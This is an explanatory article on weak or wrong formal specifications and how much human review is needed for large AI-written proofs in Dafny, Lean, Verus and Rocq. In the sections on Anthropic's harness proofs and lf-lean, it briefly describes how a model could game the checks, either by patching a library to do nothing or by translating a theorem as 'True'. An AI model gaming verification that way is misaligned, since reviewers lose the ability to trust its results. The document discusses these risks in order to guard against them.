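To show that a contract is strong, the tool writes a method that calls the original twice with the same input, then uses Dafny to try to prove that the two results are equal. Dafny verifies a call using only the called method's contract, so the proof can succeed only if the contract allows a single result for each input.

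Silva and colleagues applied this to Dafny-Synthesis, the collection of human-labelled contracts that Lahiri had also tested. In their sample, 19 of the 185 contracts that people had labelled strong (about 10%) turned out to be weak. An earlier paper, *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2025), cites an analysis that found 10% of the collection's expert-written specifications wrongly presented as correct, and reports errors or ambiguities in another 18%.

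A weak contract can be correct. If a method returns the elements two lists share and the user doesn't care about their order, the contract should allow several outputs. A strong contract may still describe the wrong behaviour. In the one case where people had labelled a contract weak and the tool classified it as strong, the contract allowed only one output, which didn't match the description.

The rate is much higher in Zeng and colleagues' own benchmark, which contains the ladder problem. Of the 359 contracts labelled strong in single-method files, 252 were weak. However, the label only records which step produced the contract. An AI model wrote one "strong" and one "weak" specification for each problem, and nobody had judged whether the "strong" ones were strong.

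Quicker tests can also miss weak contracts. *ProofPulse* (Silva, Martins and Mendes, 2026) looks for parts of the code and contract that the proof does not use, such as an unnecessary precondition. When the DafnyCert team ran ProofPulse on 3,910 methods, the tool classed 393 weak specifications as strong.

### Verified programs without a postcondition

A Dafny method can also pass verification with no postcondition. Dafny still checks that the method terminates and stays within array bounds, but not that it returns the right answer.

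Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how often this happened in a published pipeline that they reproduced with Claude Opus 4.7. The model writes a program in Dafny, the verifier checks it, and Dafny translates it into Python. They examined the output at three levels on three sets of problems:

| Level | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
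| Verifier accepts the program | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted program has a postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Postcondition refers to a predicate or function from the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The lower two rows are percentages of the accepted programs. On HumanEval, 94.7% of accepted programs had no postcondition, so the 99.1% verification rate is little evidence that the programs did what the problems asked.

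The pipeline's prompt explains much of this. Its example method has no postcondition and puts the expected answers in `expect` statements, which Dafny assumes are true during verification and checks only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues therefore blame the use of the verification rate as a measure of quality, not the pipeline. Most of the programs were still right, as about 93% of all HumanEval samples passed the basic tests.

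Failing the check in the bottom row is a reason to look at a contract, but it doesn't prove that the contract is vacuous. For a function that doubles a number, `ensures r == 2 * x` is a complete postcondition, yet it fails the check because it doesn't refer to a predicate.

A contract can also pass the check and still be wrong. Vempaty and colleagues illustrate this with a method that should return the largest number in a list. Here is a version of their example:

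```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, result: int) {
  result >= 0
}

method Maximum(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, result)
{
  result := 0;
}
```

The method should return 7 for [5, 3, 7], but it returns 0. Dafny still accepts it because `MaxCorrect(nums, result)` only requires `result >= 0`. A reviewer who reads only the `ensures` line sees the name `MaxCorrect`, which suggests that the result is the maximum. The predicate also rejects some correct answers, such as −1 for [−3, −1].

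The VCG pipeline accepts a component only if its postcondition refers to a predicate or function from the specification. Its developers used it to produce Rust programs and ran hidden tests on those in which every component had passed. On one set of problems, 124 of 1,080 verified programs failed (11.48%), and on the other, 229 of 1,545 did (14.82%). Weak specifications are one possible cause, but a program could also fail because of the translation from Dafny to Rust, a time limit or a mistake in the tests.

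Programs could also pass the tests with a bad specification. Of the 1,316 verified programs in the second set that passed the tests, only 535 passed a Post2Exe check of their preconditions and postconditions.

### Errors in verified systems

Silva and colleagues also list mistakes in verified systems larger than the benchmark problems, whose authors may take less care than engineers building systems people rely on. IronFleet, a distributed system written in Dafny, had a specification that did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once. The code did so anyway by discarding duplicate requests. Pedro Fonseca's team turned off the discarding with a small patch, and the system still verified. With that patch, a payment request that arrived twice could charge the customer twice.

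The IronSpec project found ten specification bugs in six verified Dafny systems. Each bug let an incorrect program verify. Specifications written in proof assistants have had similar problems. CompCert, a C compiler verified in Rocq, relied on a description of PowerPC processors that omitted the limit real processors place on the size of a number inside an instruction.

### Why the rates do not rank the languages

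The main audits of reference specifications and human labels give these results:

| Benchmark | Language | What counted as an error | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVER, AI agents | Lean | Contradicts the description or tests | 80 of 161 (50%) |
| CLEVER, random tests | Lean | Mostly accepts a wrong output | 18 of 161 (11%) |
| Verina | Lean | Too weak or incorrect | 16 of 189 (8%) |
| Dafny-Synthesis | Dafny | Labelled strong but allows several outputs | 19 of 185 (10%) |
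| VeriContest | Verus | Accepts a wrong output | 73 of 1,006 (7%) |

The last row covers 1,006 postconditions. Post2Exe could test 854 of them, and 60 of those were too weak. Experts checked the other 152 by hand and found that 13 were too weak. Xie and colleagues caught all of these errors before releasing the benchmark.

The top two rows of the table cover the same Lean specifications, but the error rate in the second is less than a quarter of the rate in the first. The audit method made more difference there than the language does anywhere else in the table, so the top row alone doesn't show that Lean specifications are five times as likely to be wrong.

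The way the samples were selected also favours Dafny and Verus. Silva and colleagues left out 2,612 methods that did not verify, and every VeriContest problem includes a proof that a correct program meets its specification, so neither sample could include contracts that no program can satisfy. CLEVER had no such filter, and many of its 80 errors are of this kind.

Some of the errors in Verina's Lean specifications may have started in Dafny, since 10 of the 16 faulty specifications belong to its 108 basic tasks, which were translated from Dafny programs. None of the audits covers Liquid Haskell, so they provide no error rate for refinement types.

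The audits show that careful people approve wrong specifications in every language anyone has checked. In Verina and VeriContest, at least two people had reviewed each specification. The problems were also short and clearly described, and the error counts include only what the audits' methods could find.

These percentages measure how many accepted specifications are wrong. The share of errors that reviewers miss is probably much higher. Suppose reviewers see 100 specifications, of which 25 are wrong, and reject 15 of the wrong ones. Ten of the 85 they approve are wrong, or about 12%, but they have missed 40% of the errors. Benchmark papers rarely report how many mistakes were fixed during review, so readers usually can't calculate the share of errors missed from the error rate among accepted specifications.

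### Which errors depend on the language

Sosso and colleagues attribute 48 of CLEVER's errors to Lean encoding, but only some of these depend on how Lean works. Going by their summaries, about eight involve subtraction stopping at zero or a lookup returning a made-up value. In a problem about counting vowels, for example, the specification looks at the first character of the string. If the string is empty, Lean supplies the default character, "A", which is a vowel, so the specification requires an impossible count. Dafny would have made the author show that the string was not empty.

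The mistake of requiring a condition instead of assuming it has more to do with how a specification is laid out than with the type system. In Dafny and Verus, the keyword in `requires p > 0` shows that the condition is the caller's responsibility. Verina does much the same in Lean by defining each task's precondition and postcondition separately. In CLEVER, the distinction depended on choosing the right logical symbol.

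Dafny also groups "and" before "implies", so a direct translation of the triangle formula, with the same parentheses missing, would constrain just as little. A Dafny author is less likely to make this mistake, because each rule would normally have its own `ensures` line.

A specification can state the wrong property in any language. Agarwal and colleagues describe a Verus specification, written by GPT-5.3 Codex, that should have required two numbers to have no common factor above 1. It required only that they not both be even, which allows 3 and 6. The same mistake could be written in one line of Liquid Haskell, Dafny or Lean.

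AI authors seem to make mostly errors of meaning. When Claude wrote its own Lean specifications for CLEVER, it judged ten of them wrong in the first run and two after receiving written guidelines. Nearly all of the errors concerned meaning, mostly missing constraints. Claude was marking its own work, so the true numbers may be higher. Feng and colleagues compared AI-written specifications with Verina's references and inspected the differences themselves. They found that 5 of 188 AI-written specifications departed from the intended meaning, compared with 16 faulty references written by people.

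## How much a person has to review in large verified systems

The benchmark specifications are short enough for a careful reviewer to read in full. In 2026 AI models also proved properties of software that people use every day, sometimes with millions of lines of proof. A reviewer can skip the proof. How much is left to read depends partly on the language but mostly on what the project set out to prove.

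### AlphaProof Code and Signal

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's AI agents used Lean to prove security properties of `libsignal`, the reference implementation of the protocol used by the encrypted messaging app Signal. An agent guided by people wrote the specifications. Other agents then worked on the proofs without supervision, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification.

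The proofs cover two parts of the protocol. In the first, called PQXDH, two people agree on a secret key. In the second, the Triple Ratchet, they keep changing their keys as they exchange messages. The main properties are:

- Handshake secrecy: an eavesdropper can't learn the key that the two people agree on.
- Authentication: a message that seems to come from a contact really does.
- Forward secrecy: someone who steals the current keys can't use them to read earlier messages.
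- Post-compromise security: after a theft, the conversation becomes secret again once the two sides have exchanged fresh keys.

The proofs are about machine code for AArch64, a type of processor found in most phones. They rely on a formal description of what each processor instruction does, but not on the compiler.

In its summary of DeepMind's announcement (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* gives the length of the proof as over three million lines, while the paper gives about 6.5 million. The paper's figure is better to use because the paper also counts what the proof rests on, about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor description.

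According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the agents flagged roughly 1% of the codebase for closer human review. Ganglani (2026), in *DeepMind AlphaProof Code*, reports that experts also reviewed every specification before the proof work began, so 1% is not the total that people read. The 26,000 trusted lines are a lot to read, even though they are only 0.4% of 6.5 million. At a hypothetical speed of 100 lines an hour, one person would need 260 hours, or more than six working weeks, to read them, while the whole project took four weeks.

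#### Perfect cryptography

Some of the proofs are symbolic, which means that they treat encryption as a box that nobody can open without the key. Here is a toy version in Lean, much simpler than anything Signal needs:

```
inductive Term where
  | name (label : String)
  | locked (key body : Term)

inductive Learns (sent : List Term) : Term → Prop where
  | overhear {t : Term} : t ∈ sent → Learns sent t
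  | unlock {k m : Term} :
      Learns sent (.locked k m) → Learns sent k → Learns sent m
```

A `Term` is either a named piece of data or a locked box containing another term. `Learns sent t` means that an attacker who overhears everything in `sent` can work out `t`. The attacker can learn a term by overhearing it or by opening a box that contains it after learning the key. An attacker can't learn `m` from `locked k m` alone, but can after also overhearing `k`.

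The toy model has no rule for guessing a key or finding a flaw in the encryption, so its cryptography is perfect by definition. It also has no rule for sending messages, so the attacker can only listen. A proof of authentication in this model would be worthless, because nobody in it can forge anything. A reviewer has to notice that the rule is missing without any hint from the theorem.

The other proofs are computational. They allow the attacker to guess, and show that guessing hardly helps. In a typical definition, the attacker chooses two messages, receives the encryption of one, and has to say which message was encrypted. Random guessing is right half the time, so the encryption counts as secure if no realistic attacker does noticeably better. This is closer to real cryptography, but the proofs still assume that the basic building blocks are secure.

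EconoTimes reports that the computational proofs cover attackers with ordinary computers, and that a symbolic proof covers handshake secrecy against a future quantum computer. The claim about quantum attackers therefore depends on the symbolic model, which is more idealized.

#### What the test program left out

DeepMind verified a small command-line program linked with `libsignal`, not the Signal app. The program sets up a conversation between two people and exchanges messages. EconoTimes notes that the paper excludes key generation. This is a serious limit, because an attacker who can guess a key doesn't need to break the protocol. Ganglani adds that nobody checked for crashes or memory leaks. Proving secrecy doesn't rule out crashes, because a program that crashes before sending anything reveals no secrets.

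The team tested whether its specifications could detect real mistakes by putting two historical bugs back into test versions of the program. Machine-checked proofs showed that each bug violated a symbolic security theorem. This is like running a postcondition on wrong outputs. It is good evidence that those theorems are not vacuous, though two bugs are a small sample.

#### Whether contracts could have stated it

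Dafny can define something like `Learns`, so a Dafny user could state the symbolic properties as lemmas about a model. The definitions would be about as long as in Lean. The computational properties need probability, which Mathlib already defines but a Dafny user would mostly have to build. For these properties, a richer logic with a large library probably saves the reviewer some reading, although nobody has written both versions to compare.

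Contracts are a more natural choice for the cryptographic routines that the protocol uses. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes CryptoProver, which verified curve25519-dalek, a library that Signal uses. Its inputs are a fixed set of trusted definitions and axioms, including the Verus standard library, and contracts for curve25519-dalek's public functions. The original developers of curve25519-dalek had reported that three people spent five months verifying it. CryptoProver also verified an implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher against the published standard.

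A reviewer of that project reads the trusted definitions and the contracts for what each public function should return. The contracts don't cover attackers, so they don't directly address whether a conversation is secret. Much of the extra text in AlphaProof Code addresses this harder question and would have been necessary in any language.

### Anthropic's proofs from existing tests

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal methods company, in which Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project used fuzz tests instead of having someone write a new specification for each library. Fuzz tests feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs and look for crashes.

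A fuzz test needs a harness, a short function that receives some bytes and decides what to do with them. Here is a simplified one in C for a compression library:

```
int harness(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
  Buffer packed   = compress(data, size);
  Buffer restored = decompress(packed);
  assert(same_bytes(restored, data, size));
  return 0;
}
```

The `assert` line crashes the program if the restored data differ from the original. Fuzzing can test this on millions of inputs, but a proof that the harness never crashes covers every input and establishes a round-trip property much like lean-zip's main theorem. A programmer who knows C can read this specification without learning Rocq.

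Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain how the project turned a harness into a theorem:

1. A compiler combines the library and the harness into one program for RISC-V, a type of processor. It adds checks that turn invalid memory accesses into crashes.
2. A tool combines this program with formal models of RISC-V and Linux to produce the theorem. It requires the program to end normally on every input smaller than 64 MB.
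3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library, and the tool produces a new theorem about the patched program.

The last step lets the model cheat by patching the library to do nothing. The project therefore penalized patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logged every patch for an audit. The patches are short, but a person has to review them too.

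A typical proof is about 600,000 lines long, and the project proved theorems about 239 harnesses, which suggests a total of about 143 million lines. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports 180 million, which is fairly close. Keles writes of a billion lines, which looks too high.

People can skip all of this if they trust the harness, the theorem statement, the models of RISC-V and Linux, Rocq, and the machine it runs on. All 239 theorems share the two models, so each further library adds only its own harness to the reading. This greatly reduces how much people have to read, but the reduction comes from reusing short tests that programmers had already written.

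#### Callers the harness leaves out

Lim and colleagues object that nobody wrote these harnesses as specifications. A harness usually makes one fixed series of calls, so the proof doesn't cover a program that calls the library differently.

They illustrate this with a library that reads data in chunks. Suppose the data are 64 bytes long and a program asks for 40 bytes twice. The first call returns bytes 0 to 39. The second should return only the remaining 24, but the library compares the request with the total length instead of the remaining length. Since 40 is less than 64, it copies 40 bytes and reads 16 bytes past the end. A proof that the harness never crashes is correct but doesn't rule out this bug, because the harness opens the data, reads once and closes it, and the bug only appears on a second read.

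A Dafny contract would cover the second call. Here `data` is a constant sequence and `pos` is the current position:

```
method Read(len: nat) returns (chunk: seq<int>)
  requires pos <= |data|
  modifies this
  ensures old(pos) <= pos <= |data|
  ensures chunk == data[old(pos)..pos]
```

Dafny has to verify the method for every starting position and every length, not only for the first call. The faulty version would move `pos` from 40 to 80, which breaks the first postcondition. Every call leaves `pos` in a valid place, so the next call starts from a valid place too, however many calls there are.

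A restricted specification could therefore have stated this safety property, and for more callers than the harness covers. The harness is shorter to read partly because it covers less. The restricted specification would also have needed a contract for each public function, and someone would have had to rewrite or annotate the C code for a verifier.

For 29 of the libraries, Lim and colleagues found that the harness mentioned, on average, only 22.1% of the functions that other programs can call. The figure was 58.0% for zlib, 30.3% for Zstandard and 6.5% for cJSON. Even when the harness mentions a function, it may call that function in only one way.

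They used AI agents to write longer "verification harnesses", in which the input bytes determine which functions are called and in what order. These raised the average coverage to 89.3%. The agents also wrote 234 rules in temporal logic, such as one requiring a program to open a file before reading it. The rules were tested with spot checks and a language model, and people then reviewed the harnesses. Nobody has yet published proofs for these harnesses. Such proofs would be harder because the harnesses allow any number of calls.

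The paper's own example shows how easily a reviewer can miss a restriction. Lim and colleagues say their harness for the chunk reader models all legal uses of the library. A legal request can be for any length up to 64 bytes, the size of the caller's buffer. The harness chooses the length with `arg % sizeof(buf)`, the remainder after dividing by 64, so it never makes the 64-byte request that the original fuzz test makes. Dividing by `sizeof(buf) + 1` would fix this. The harness also keeps only one reader open at a time, though the paper says elsewhere that programs may have several.

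They left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two large cryptographic libraries, because each offers more than 2,000 functions. They did not want to trust an unreviewed harness, and one covering every function would have been too long for people to review properly, which ruled these libraries out before proof became a problem.

The choice of processor also limits what the theorems cover. Most servers and desktop computers use x86 processors, so they run a different compiled version of each library. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) reports a first proof for a complete x86 program on Linux, but notes that x86 is considerably harder to model than RISC-V. People also have to trust the processor model.

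### A translation checked against its original

In an earlier project, lf-lean, Theorem used AI to translate all 1,276 statements in a Rocq textbook into Lean. In its post about the project, Theorem claims that the amount of human oversight can stay constant however large such a task becomes. People review one program, a specification generator, which produces the correctness theorem for every statement.

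The generator, rocq-dove, reads the Rocq original and produces a theorem that any correct translation must satisfy. An AI model writes the Lean version. Another tool imports the Lean version into Rocq, so that both versions are in the same language, and the model proves that they match. A grader checks the proof, the theorem statement and the assumptions.

The difficult part is defining "match". For types, the developers start from isomorphism, meaning that values can be converted from one type to the other and back without loss. Functions match if matching inputs give matching outputs. For example, if the Rocq numbers 2 and 3 match the Lean numbers 2 and 3, both versions of addition must return matching versions of 5. A translation that replaced addition with Lean's subtraction would return 0 and fail.

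Isomorphism alone would be useless for theorems, because Lean treats all proofs of a true statement as equal, which makes any two true statements isomorphic. A model could translate "this compiler is correct" as `True` and pass. The developers therefore also require the parts of the two statements to match.

Reviewers have to get this definition right, but then nobody has to judge 1,276 separate theorems. The problem with true statements could have affected every theorem in the book if reviewers had missed it.

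Models translated 1,237 of the statements without help. Six very hard statements blocked the remaining 39, and people spent about 15 hours solving those six. The often-quoted "two person-days" therefore mainly measures work on proofs and translations, not the time needed to review the generator.

The result took about 215,000 lines of proof for 6,000 lines of Rocq and 25,000 lines of Lean. A reader doesn't have to read the Lean version if they trust the textbook, the generator, the import tool, and an extra axiom that treats two of Rocq's kinds of logical statement as the same.

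#### Where constant oversight fails

The method works only if people already trust the original. The Rocq textbook is a good case because many students and teachers have read it. An ordinary program may have mistakes that nobody has noticed. If a shop's old code wrongly charges for delivery on an order of exactly $50, a translation proved to match it will do the same.

New software has no original to compare with. The developers reply that many new features are transformations of existing ones, so their specifications follow from the old specifications. This is reasonable for a faster sorting function, which should return what the slower one did. But if the shop starts offering free delivery to students, someone must specify how the new behaviour differs from the old. A team that adds 100 such rules must review 100 new statements.

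Constant oversight also applies only within one kind of task. A generator for Rocq-to-Lean translation can handle another Rocq book, but translating C into Rust would need a different generator, with its own definition of when a translation matches the original.

The general theorem needs a rich logic because it compares types and statements as well as ordinary values. Default Liquid Haskell can't express it, and it would be very awkward in Dafny. But for two versions of a simple function, such as `SumTo`, a contract that requires the same result from both is enough. The reader saves effort because a trusted original exists, and this works in either family.

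### Cedar's move from Dafny to Lean

Cedar, Amazon's access-control language, offers the closest thing to a direct comparison, because its developers have written its reference model in both Dafny and Lean.

A Cedar policy either permits or forbids certain requests. One basic property is that if any policy that applies to a request forbids it, the answer is to deny it, whatever the other policies permit. A simplified Dafny lemma would be:

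```
lemma ForbidWins(req: Request, policies: set<Policy>)
  requires exists p :: p in policies && p.effect == Forbid && Applies(p, req)
  ensures Authorize(req, policies) == Deny
```

And in Lean:

```
theorem forbid_wins (req : Request) (policies : List Policy)
    (h : ∃ p ∈ policies, p.effect = .forbid ∧ Applies p req) :
    authorize req policies = .deny := ...
```

Someone who can read one can soon learn to read the other. Both depend on `Applies`, which has to describe how Cedar evaluates a policy, so most of what a reviewer must read is in the model.

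The developers said they chose Lean for its small trusted base, its libraries, its editor support and the speed of its compiled programs. They did not say that the specifications would be easier to read in Lean, or that Dafny could not express them. The move is therefore evidence about proofs and tools, and only weak evidence about reviewing specifications.

As described in 2024, the project's Lean model had fewer than 2,000 lines and the proofs had several thousand. Customers run a separate version written in Rust, which is much longer because it also has to be fast and give useful error messages.

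To check that the two versions agree, the developers run both on randomly generated policies and requests and look for any difference in the results. The model's speed matters because these tests run it millions of times. The developers report that the proofs exposed four bugs in the part of Cedar that checks policies for errors, and that this comparison and other randomized tests exposed 21 more in various parts of the system.

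This arrangement keeps the specification short and readable but weakens its link to the running code. The tests could miss a difference between the two if the generator never produces a policy that reveals it. AlphaProof Code avoids this problem by proving theorems about the machine code, but its readers have to trust a description of the processor, while Cedar's readers have to trust the Rust compiler and the tests.

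### Proof text and reviewed text

The four projects count different things, so the sizes in this table are only roughly comparable:

| Project | Proof | What people have to review or trust | Who wrote the statements | Could a restricted language state them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Code | 6.5 million lines | 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description | An agent guided by people | Symbolic properties yes, others with many new definitions |
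| Anthropic and Theorem | About 600,000 lines per harness | One harness each, plus shared models of RISC-V and Linux | A tool, from programmers' existing tests | Yes, with a contract for each function |
| lf-lean | 215,000 lines | The generator, the import tool and 6,000 lines of Rocq | A tool, from the original | Only for simple functions |
| Cedar | Several thousand lines | A model of under 2,000 lines, plus tests | Cedar's developers | Yes, they first did so in Dafny |

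A higher ratio of proof to trusted text doesn't make a system easier to review. AlphaProof Code has about 250 lines of proof for each trusted line and Cedar has only a few, but AlphaProof Code's trusted text is more than ten times as long as Cedar's model. Doubling the length of AlphaProof Code's proofs would double its ratio without reducing the amount a person has to read.

Some published line counts leave out the text that matters most to a reviewer. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports about 5,100 AI-written theorems with 125,000 lines of proof, but the line count excludes the theorem statements and auxiliary definitions. Most of the theorems are probably intermediate steps that nobody has to read. A reviewer still needs to know which ones do need reading and how many definitions they depend on.

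The next project may also need less review than the length of the trusted text suggests. A team that verifies another AArch64 program can reuse DeepMind's description of the processor, and one that verifies another C library can reuse Theorem's models of RISC-V and Linux. People can test these definitions against real machines, and they have another reason to look for mistakes with each new proof. A definition of what one particular program should do hasn't had this scrutiny, so a reviewer with limited time should usually start there.
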